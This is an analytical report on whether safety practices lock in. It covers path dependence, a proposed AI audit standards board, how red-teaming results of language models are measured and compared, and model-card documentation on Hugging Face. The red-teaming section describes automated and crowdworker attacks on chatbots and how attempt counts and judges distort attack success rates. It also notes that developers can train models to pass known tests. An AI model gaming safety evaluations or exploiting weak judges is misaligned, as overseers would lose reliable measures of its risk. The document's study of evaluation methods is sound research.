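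The closest parallel for software is old machinery whose parts have to fit together. British railways kept using small coal wagons until after the Second World War. According to research by Scott, cited by Puffert, modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. A hospital that has built a review template into its purchasing and records systems might face a small version of this problem.

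New railway lines nearly always took the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. This is good evidence that comparability between organisations matters, but it doesn't cover comparability with an organisation's own past. Being unable to compare new red-teaming results with past ones sounds like a strong reason to keep a mediocre test, though the history of track gauges can't show how strong it is.

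A hospital would have legal cover if it could defend itself after an accident by showing that it did what other hospitals do. The nearest evidence is about computer passwords. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) found seven organisations still recommending regular password changes, although research had shown that the security benefit is minimal. The paper asks, but does not establish, whether organisations want to be seen enforcing strong security. Looking careful also isn't quite the same as being safe from a lawsuit.

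### When a fixed practice is a failure

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they deny that this alone shows anything has gone wrong. Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees:

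- **First degree:** an early choice persists and does no harm. Hospitals use template A, and B would have been no better.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- **Third degree:** the choice is worse, and people know, or knew at the time, of a better one that was worth its full cost. They still don't adopt it.

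Only the third degree, a known and avoidable error, counts as a failure for Liebowitz and Margolis.

When organisations keep a practice because of switching costs, they may or may not be making an avoidable error. Suppose ten laboratories would each gain 5 if they all adopted a better red-teaming protocol, but nothing by adopting it alone. Switching costs each of them 3, so none wants to go first, although together they would end up 20 better off. If a standards body could arrange the change for 5, staying put is an avoidable error. If the negotiations would cost 30, Liebowitz and Margolis would say the laboratories are right to stay where they are.

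Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors are rare because whoever spots one can usually profit by correcting it. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned option B could pay the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. They offer the history of video recorders as evidence. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS was outselling it within months of launching there in 1977 because VHS tapes ran longer. Puffert adds that manufacturers then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, so increasing returns helped the newcomer win.

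This reasoning is less reassuring for safety practices. A review template usually has no owner who could subsidise early users and charge later ones, and a company that sold one would promote it even if it wasn't the best. Patients would also gain from a better template, but they don't choose it and can't easily pool money to pay for it.

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY succeeded because of early accidents and that typists had been unable to leave it for the superior Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they had found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. They cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, and concluded that retraining would never pay. Laboratory work also weighs against David's argument. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) reports that Hossain and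 Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

Puffert defends David but concedes that retraining wouldn't pay. He argues that David's main claim was about how QWERTY won, and that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the evidence about typing schools. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls the critics' reasoning circular. They say that a serious loss can't persist because somebody would profit by ending it, but this assumes that markets correct their own failures. David also asks why the critics don't have to prove that the loss is small.

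David is right about the circularity, but QWERTY is still weak evidence of an expensive mistake. The coal wagons are much better evidence, since the potential savings were large and the problem was solved soon after the state came to own both railways and collieries. Puffert still hesitates to call the delay an avoidable error, because nobody has worked out whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

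### Central standards can also fix a mistake

A central standard can spread a bad habit too, so the fact that early practice becomes fixed does not show that an authority should set the standard before habits form. In 2003, Bill Burr of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote password guidance that recommended a mix of characters and a new password every 90 days. Reilly (2017) reports in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* that Burr came to regret much of it.

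NIST reversed its advice on regular password changes in 2017. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) quotes the explanation that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, and then make a small alteration, such as increasing a number, that an attacker can guess. By 2025 NIST had gone from advising against forced periodic changes to prohibiting them.

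Websites changed more slowly. More than five years after the 2017 update, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) found that 42.1% of the sites it examined had rules that fit NIST's 2004 guidelines, while 30.8% fit the 2017 ones. These figures cover rules for creating passwords, not for how often to change them, and a site may match a guideline without having followed it. They still suggest that withdrawing a bad standard is much easier than undoing its effects.

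Governments can also start the process that Arthur describes. Puffert summarises Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor, the dominant type of nuclear reactor, came from submarines. Officials rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear power. Engineers then gained so much experience with the design that it remained the sensible choice for each new plant, although other designs might have proved better with the same development. A binding early central choice has a further disadvantage, because there may be no organisations left using an alternative to compare it with.

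### A standing board for AI audits

One response is to make a central standard easier to change. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI systems go out of date too quickly to be safe. They say a standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023.

One problem is that a model's risks depend on what people build around it. Developers had assumed that models which only produce text couldn't carry out long plans. In early 2023 AutoGPT, a program that runs several copies of a model together, made such plans possible, and no internal audit had tested for this. Questions from published tests can also leak into the data that developers use to train the next model, which weakens the tests. Manheim and colleagues also complain that no body can declare an old proposal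 obsolete.

They propose a permanent board that involves developers, auditors, regulators and representatives of the public. It would set lasting principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, and keep revising the detailed guidance under them. If a new program let existing models carry out long plans, the board could tell auditors what to test for without waiting for a new law. Its standards would cover the system itself, the company's governance and particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Auditors would examine the whole development process and report serious faults even if the company had fixed them during the audit.

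Manheim and colleagues are less clear about how much power the board would have. They say that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers, but elsewhere they want standard-setters to define tests that a model must pass before its developer can continue developing or release it. A board that could set such tests would be much closer to a regulator.

A board could solve the problem of the ten laboratories by telling them all to change protocol at once. But each revision would still require retraining, and new results would not be comparable with earlier ones, so even a well-run board would have reasons to revise the protocol less often than the technology changes.

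American auditing shows how slowly such a board can move. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to take over the writing of auditing standards from the accountants' own association. The association wanted to keep the job, the SEC Historical Society recounts, and in April 2003 the new board adopted the association's existing standards as an interim measure. Gary Gensler, who became chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, said in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* that 42 of those 49 interim standards were still in use when he arrived. The association had meanwhile updated many of its own standards for auditing private companies, revising its rules faster than the independent board that had replaced it.

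The interim standards on how audit firms control the quality of their work have lasted even longer and, according to the PCAOB, will stay in force until 15 December 2026. By Manheim and colleagues' own reasoning, an AI board that took 23 years to replace its first rules would be useless.

The replacement for these rules also shows how hard it is to rule out capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. The PCAOB's 2024 version required firms that audit more than 100 companies to appoint an independent person to check their judgements about their own quality controls. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the five-seat board, including, as chair, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*, 2026). In September the PCAOB (2026) voted to drop the independent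 check, subject to the SEC's approval, before any firm had to use it.

Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the check, while members of the PCAOB's investor group wanted to keep it. The chair objected that a reviewer whom the firm chooses, pays and can dismiss isn't a reliable safeguard. This is a fair point, and Manheim and colleagues make a similar one about audits that AI developers control. But it is equally a reason to make the reviewer more independent, which the chair thought would be difficult in private firms. The board also considered keeping the check for the five largest firms, and one member who voted for the whole package doubted that it would seriously burden them.

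The vote shows that a permanent board can weaken standards as well as strengthen them, but it doesn't prove capture. Because the board can revise its standards to address new risks, the companies it oversees can also ask it to require less. Manheim and colleagues admit that a board wouldn't solve capture by itself, and they leave others to settle its funding and governance, which would determine how independent it is.

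Other organisations are already working on parts of the problem. In July 2025, the UK's national standards body, BSI, published a standard for firms that assess how companies govern their AI (BSI, 2025). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes Averi, an institute that a former OpenAI policy chief founded to set standards for audits of AI models. If auditors train their staff and build their software around these early efforts, a later board may have to start by adopting what is already in place, as the PCAOB did.

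### Telling lock-in from delay

A rising share of organisations with the better practice suggests delay, but it takes years to observe. Some other signs could appear sooner.

An established organisation that has to replace something anyway is in much the same position as a new one, so its choice helps show whether early practice has become fixed. If a hospital admits that another review template is better but still has the old one built into its new software, old equipment can't explain the decision. Similarly, none of the track from the first modern railways is still in use, yet more than half the world's railway routes use the same gauge as those railways did.

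Comparing well-connected organisations with isolated ones can also help test for lock-in. If shared staff, vendors and data keep a practice in place, organisations with few such ties should abandon it first. Cowan and Gunby found something like this in farming, according to Puffert. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects need their neighbours to stop spraying, so the change is harder where many farms lie close together. If isolated hospitals are just as slow to change as connected ones, a tight budget is a more likely explanation than lock-in.

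By this measure, outdated password rules look more like delayed change than fixed practice. A website can stop requiring new passwords every 90 days without waiting for other websites, and the change probably costs little. Ignorance, inertia or a wish to look careful would explain their persistence better than increasing returns.

The most direct evidence would come from an attempt to coordinate a change. Suppose a standards body asks all ten laboratories to commit to adopting the better red-teaming protocol on the same date. If they had refused to switch alone but now switch within a few months, they were probably waiting for one another. If they still refuse, they have some other reason. Each laboratory may lose more than it gains by switching, or they may not believe that the new protocol is better.

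## Red-teaming in AI laboratories: whether results can be compared

Laboratories can't know whether a new red-teaming protocol is better than the old one unless they can compare what the two find. The argument for letting practitioners experiment first assumes that such comparisons are possible. Red-teaming is a good test of this assumption because laboratories have tried many protocols and published some of what they learned.

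### From finding weaknesses to counting them

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for groups that modelled how the Soviet Union might behave. Computer-security specialists later adopted the idea and attacked their own systems to test them. Such a red team produces a list of weaknesses to fix, which is not meant to show how much safer one organisation is than another.

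AI laboratories kept the attacker's role but also began counting how often attacks succeeded. At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the whole procedure in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) decided which answers were offensive. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing model to provoke the chatbot more effectively, and one version succeeded over 40% of the time with the same chatbot and classifier. The higher rate also came from a narrower search, in which 78% of that version's questions contained the same word.

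Later that year Anthropic published a much larger study with human testers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to chatbots of various sizes and designs and try to make them behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success each time, from 0 to 4. The instructions didn't define harm, so the workers decided for themselves what counted.

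To check these ratings, three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original workers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the original workers raised it to 0.55, which Ganguli and colleagues still call only fair.

The choice of measure also affected the findings. The workers' own ratings showed no clear relation between a model's size and how hard it was to attack. But Ganguli and colleagues also had the conversations scored by a model trained to recognise harmless answers. By that score, larger chatbots trained on human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones.

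Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they had worked "in isolation" and would have liked a wider community to help settle who should red-team, what to tell the testers and what counts as a successful attack. They also warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private, since the results can be embarrassing or sensitive. Anthropic nevertheless released its whole set of attacks, although the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000 and any rival could use the data for free.

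According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tested GPT-4 before release. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model, for example by collecting more training data on refusing requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Ganguli and colleagues had admitted that they didn't know whether their crowdworkers could judge answers on such subjects. The two exercises therefore tested for partly different things, and a count of failures from one would reveal little about the other.

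### How far practice diverged

By 2024 enough material was public for Feffer and colleagues to survey six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises included the GPT-4 and Anthropic work, tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and DeepMind's Gopher, and a public event at the hacker conference DEFCON. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who the testers were, what time and access the testers had, and what happened to the results.

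Some of the differences between the six exercises were large. One focused on risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but two developers reported red-teaming that lasted six or seven months. Only three exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study released every attack. None disclosed its full cost, and none led the developer to withhold the model.

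Of the 104 research papers, 69 tested only for harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 tested only for harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private information. So in most of this research, two competent teams could disagree about whether an attack had worked.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming needs more guidance and requirements from above, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They could study only what companies had disclosed, so undisclosed practice may have been better. They also found that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The exercises were useful to the developers who ran them, even though outsiders couldn't have used the results to rank the models.

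Interviews with red-teamers suggest that practice varies within organisations for reasons that have little to do with experiment. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, ten of them at technology companies. Outside contractors described red-teaming as simulated hacking, while company staff emphasised how systems and users respond more than contractors did. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the product was built, when serious findings would be expensive to act on. One contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win.

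Some testers also worked from official lists. A risk expert brought in to test a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the system repeat them. Such lists make testing uniform, but testers may miss harms that aren't on them. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably go after the worst. Ren and colleagues' interviews show that a clean result may depend on what a manager wants as well as on how safe the model is. They can't show how common any of this is at the largest laboratories, because the sample is small and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience.

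### What an attack success rate measures

Most researchers now summarise their red-teaming results as an attack success rate, usually defined as the share of attacks that succeed. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used one. A single percentage seems to be what a standard-setter needs to compare laboratories' methods.

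Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers generally count goals, not attacks. A goal is something the tester wants the model to do, such as help with a fraud. One researcher may try each goal once, while another may try it hundreds of times and record a success if any attempt works.

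They explain the problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the usual one. This sounds like good news until we learn that the researchers counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other. The percentages are correct, but they estimate different things. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful:

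- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, as two-year survival and three-year survival are not.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate must be a sound measurement of its own underlying probability.

To meet the first condition, testers have to say what the probability refers to. Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker knows and can do. Testers must also say how they combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

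### When the number of attempts decides the result

Suppose three laboratories each test a model on 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is given any of the requests, and model B has a 2% chance. Model C always gives a harmful answer to 10 of the requests and never to the other 90. Assume that attempts are independent.

If testers make 20 attempts at each request and count the request as a success when any attempt works, all 20 attempts fail against model B with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Its attack success rate is therefore about 33%.

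| | One attempt per request | Twenty attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 64% |
| Model B | 2% | 33% |
| Model C | 10% | 10% |

If model A's laboratory makes one attempt per request and model B's makes twenty, they will publish attack success rates of 5% and 33%. Model A will look more than six times as safe, although model B is safer whenever both face the same test.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published study that compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 chances at each request, while the other had a single final answer. With 392 chances, a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. The first method may have been better, but these figures can't establish that.

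Giving every model the same number of attempts removes this mismatch, but which model looks safer can still depend on that number. B looks safer than C with one attempt and much less safe with twenty. Both results are correct. One attempt better represents an ordinary user who asks once, and twenty better represent someone determined to succeed. Anyone who sets a standard number of attempts is therefore also choosing which kind of user the test represents.

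### When the judge decides the result

Someone, or something, has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Testers often give this job to another AI model or a simple program, because people are too slow and expensive. Such a judge can miss harmful answers and can also flag harmless ones. With one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate it will report on average is:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

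Suppose models D and E each give harmful answers to 20 requests out of 100. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. It wrongly flags 5% of D's harmless answers but 25% of E's, because E tends to name the dangerous thing it is refusing to discuss. The judge therefore flags 22% of D's answers (18 harmful and 4 harmless) and 38% of E's (18 harmful and 20 harmless). The models are equally safe, and D looks much safer only because the judge wrongly flags fewer of its harmless answers.

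Using the same judge for both models didn't prevent this, and equal overall accuracy wouldn't either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is right 80% of the time on each of two models and both have a true rate of 50%, yet the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%.

Testers can correct the error if they know how large it is for each model. To find out, they would need people to check a sample of each model's answers. For E, they could then subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divide by the gap between the judge's two rates: (0.38 − 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report how well the judge did on each model.

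They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models by attack success rate. With a judge based on fixed rules, the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

If the requests are poorly chosen, the results can mislead even when the judge scores every response correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and found that they included questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activity, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list partly means that the model answers reasonable questions.

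### How much a change of judge matters in practice

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of the judge directly. They collected 2,080 answers from two of Meta's older Llama models under two attack methods, then had eight judges from the research literature score the same answers. One of the researchers also labelled half the answers by hand.

On the hand-labelled half, all eight judges agreed about 928 of 1,040 answers, but their disagreements over the other 112 were enough to change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier had missed many answers that contained fake news or fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs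 or weapons.

Some comparisons are still useful. The other six judges placed the two models within a percentage point of each other, and the gap found by the HarmBench classifier could have been due to chance once Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. All eight judges also rated the same attack method as stronger, by at least 58 points. Large differences can therefore remain when the judge changes, but a customer choosing between two well-defended models may be comparing scores only a few points apart.

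Many researchers don't choose their criteria with much care. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave none, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judge. Many teams end up using the same few datasets and judges, which is a form of convergence.

A team that has saved its models' answers probably isn't locked in to a bad judge. It can run a better one over those answers, including answers from earlier years, without repeating the attacks, so the fear of losing a long run of past results is a weaker reason to keep the old judge than it first appears. But the records have to be detailed. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't good enough. Rescoring also can't make up for attacks that were never tried.

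### What official definitions and guidance settle

The US government adopted the term "red-teaming" before practitioners had agreed on what it meant. *Executive Order 14110*, in the Federal Register (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, observed that this definition was broader than the usual security one and didn't strictly require adversarial methods.

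So the order defined the purpose of red-teaming but little else. All six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey would probably have met its definition, which didn't specify who should test, which harms to look for, how many attempts to make or what to report. The order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines that might have filled these gaps, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the White House confirmed in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

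NIST produced a guide to the risks of generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two exercises from autumn 2024 related to it. The first, NIST's own pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three AI models fail in set scenarios, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. In the second, testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software from four suppliers. The organisers asked them to find failures and to judge whether NIST's guide was a useful framework for the work.

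Asking practitioners to test the guidance as well as the product is a sensible way to write a standard, and close to what Dorf and Sabel had in mind. But a list of risks only gives two teams the same headings for their findings, and they may still use different judges or numbers of attempts. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for the non-profit organisation that ran the exercises, report a common complaint that popular lists are too general to apply without adapting them to local norms, so their exercise with Singapore's government covered nine countries and languages. Japan's AI Safety Institute has its own guide to red-teaming methods, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists among its references.

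The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, also described "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'", according to Feffer and colleagues. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't resolve this, because it covers how an organisation runs its processes, and a customer can't use it to determine whether two success rates mean the same thing.

Shared benchmarks come closer to a technical standard for the rates themselves. HarmBench, for example, gives everyone the same judge, which removes one source of disagreement, but the judge may still be more accurate on some models' answers than on others'. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that comparisons can mislead even when researchers have standardised the entire set-up.

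A newer US order calls for a classified government process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can also choose to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. CyberScoop reports that the arrangement is largely voluntary and much weaker than an earlier draft. If several companies take part, officials may be able to compare their models on one test, but the public couldn't check a classified comparison, and it would cover only cyber capabilities.

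### Whether laboratories should keep different tests

One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't easily train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. If they know the questions, they can teach the model to refuse those questions and little else. This is a large part of the case for variety in red-teaming. The rest is that different threats need different tests, since a crowdworker who is good at provoking insults may be unable to tell whether instructions for making a chemical would work.

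The early experiments support this defence. Anthropic had previously concluded from a fixed set of test prompts that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it noticeably safer. Live testers in a study by Ganguli and colleagues found such models no harder to attack than models without the full instructions. Anthropic's staff also found a type of failure that appeared in none of the 38,961 crowdworker attacks. At DeepMind, Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated testing concentrate on different failures. A regulator who had required just one of these methods in 2022 would have missed what the others found.

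Comparability also matters less when the aim is to find a fault and fix it. One dangerous answer is worth knowing about however many attempts it took to produce, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming from their criticism. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat red-teaming as an audit. A public ranking by attack success rate could well have this effect.

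These are good reasons for laboratories to run different tests, but they don't justify leaving out how the tests worked. A laboratory can choose its own testers and targets and still publish its definition of harm, the number of attempts per request, and how often the judge was wrong on each model. Wan and colleagues recommend much of this, along with trying more than one judge. Little of this information would help an attacker, and it would show readers when results can't be compared, as with one laboratory's cybersecurity test and another's test for hate speech.

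Laboratories may not disclose their testing methods voluntarily. A laboratory that made twenty attempts per request and published a 33% attack success rate would look bad beside a rival that published 5% without mentioning that it had tried each request only once. Each has a reason to wait until the others disclose too. A common reporting format could solve this, but a manager could still ask staff to test less aggressively, which is a reason to have outsiders do some of the testing.

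A standards body could add a small shared test to the laboratories' own, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. When the questions change, a worse score could mean that the model has got worse or that the test has got harder, and the certifier of the sepsis alert could not tell which from the score. But a laboratory can keep last year's model unchanged and run it on both versions of the test. Suppose attacks on the old model succeed 10% of the time on last year's questions and 15% on this year's. If attacks on the new model succeed 12% of the time on this year's questions, and the judge is equally reliable on both models, the new model is safer on that test, even though 12% is higher than the 10% published a year earlier.

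## Model cards on open repositories: whether good practice spreads

If good practice spreads by itself, it should spread among model cards, which are an easier test than red-teaming. Anyone can read the cards on a public website, see which ones are useful and copy their layout in minutes.

### The nine sections of the original card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed the card and was presented at a conference the following year. The card was meant to let people compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance measures. It has nine sections, shown here with invented entries for a sepsis alert.

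| Section | What it contains | Entry for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, licence | Version 2, released in March |
| Intended use | Uses the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Adult wards, not children's wards |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, type of hospital |
| Metrics | How the developer measures performance | Share of sepsis cases caught |
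| Evaluation data | The data behind the test results | Records from three hospitals |
| Training data | The data the model learned from | Records from twelve city hospitals |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group separately | 90% caught in patients up to 75, 40% in older ones |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms, steps to reduce them | Staff may trust the alert and check patients less often |
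| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | Nobody has tested it in a rural clinic |

The design is most distinctive in giving separate results for each group. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 sepsis cases are in patients aged 75 or under. The invented alert then catches 85% of cases overall, and a hospital that saw only this figure might install it on a ward for elderly patients, where it would miss most sepsis cases.

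*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that Mitchell and colleagues filled in model cards for two real models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. But users can compare models only if many developers publish the same kind of card, and nobody could require them to.

### How Hugging Face spread the format

Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models, gave model cards a standard location. Programmers already usually put a README, a text file that introduces a project, in the same folder as their code. On Hugging Face, this file is the model card and serves as the model's front page. It can include labelled fields that software can read, such as the licence, languages and training datasets. The rest is ordinary text, and the company provides a template, a guidebook and an online tool for writing it.

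The result is a fairly uniform format that no regulator ordered, though it differs somewhat from the original card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sections as Training, Evaluation, Uses, Limitations, Environmental Impact, Citation and How to Start. Results by group don't have their own section, so a developer can easily overlook them.

### What developers fill in

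Liang and colleagues looked at all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A well-known research group is more likely both to write a card and to attract users, so this doesn't show that cards make models popular.

They measured completeness with a program that searched headings and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted towards Environmental Impact. The program could assign about 90% of the sections to a category. It detects whether a developer wrote something on a subject, but not whether the text is accurate or useful.

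| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training is easy to document because developers had to choose the settings anyway. Limitations take more work because someone has to look for failures, and the findings may put users off. Hugging Face's user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that Limitations and Uses were the hardest sections to write.

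Effort seems to explain the figures for Environmental Impact too. Of the 639 cards that covered it, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had apparently inserted automatically. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards, whose authors may have written the section themselves.

A filled-in section can also be less informative than it looks. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the Limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. A disclaimer may protect the developer without telling anyone where the model fails. Evaluation sections tended to give scores for the whole test set, so reporting scores by group seems to have spread much less than model cards themselves.

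The gap between sections was also growing. Allowing for differences between kinds of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards covering limitations fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share covering training rose by about 0.2. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so recently added models soon made up a large part of the total. Their developers may have written thinner cards from the start, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that individual developers were getting more careless.

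### Whether a better card attracts users

Good documentation could spread without any rule if it brought developers something they wanted, such as more users. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each.

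The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change. This comparison group helps separate the effect of the cards from anything that changed downloads across the site.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect there. This isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should affect the comparison models too. They acknowledge that the sample was small. With only 16 models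 in the second batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show which part of the card helped, because the experiment added instructions for running the model and a list of its faults at the same time. Clear instructions probably attract users, while the list of faults may drive some away. Download counts also don't measure whether people ended up with models that suited them better.

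Another reason for doubt is that the cards take little time to write. If 40 minutes of work reliably brought 29% more downloads, it would be odd for so many popular models to lack a proper card. Either few developers knew about the benefit, or it is smaller than it appeared in the second batch.

### Why later counts disagree

Other studies of Hugging Face report very different levels of documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of the 100 cards it examined. But Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found metrics for none of 97,940 models.

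An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model and what its developer has disclosed about it. Erfan and colleagues started with 2.9 million public models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. They then used a program from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, to read each model's page, fill in an inventory and give it a completeness score out of 100.

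The average score of 54 out of 100 overstates how much information developers supplied, because 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the inventory's own serial number, which every inventory had. The lowest score was 46.6. Coverage of model card fields averaged only 19.5%. About 39% of the inventories listed datasets, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment.

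The program found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. It almost certainly failed to recognise such statements, since some developers of so many models must have explained what a model was for, as many of the Uses sections that Liang and colleagues analysed did. The same is probably true of the missing metrics. Erfan and colleagues warn that limits in how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear.

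| Study | Models it counted | What it treated as coverage | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with a card, in 2022 | Keywords in headings or text | 15.4% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 with a card | A rating of how much detail the card gave | Over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, in 2026 | A field that a program managed to fill in | 0% |

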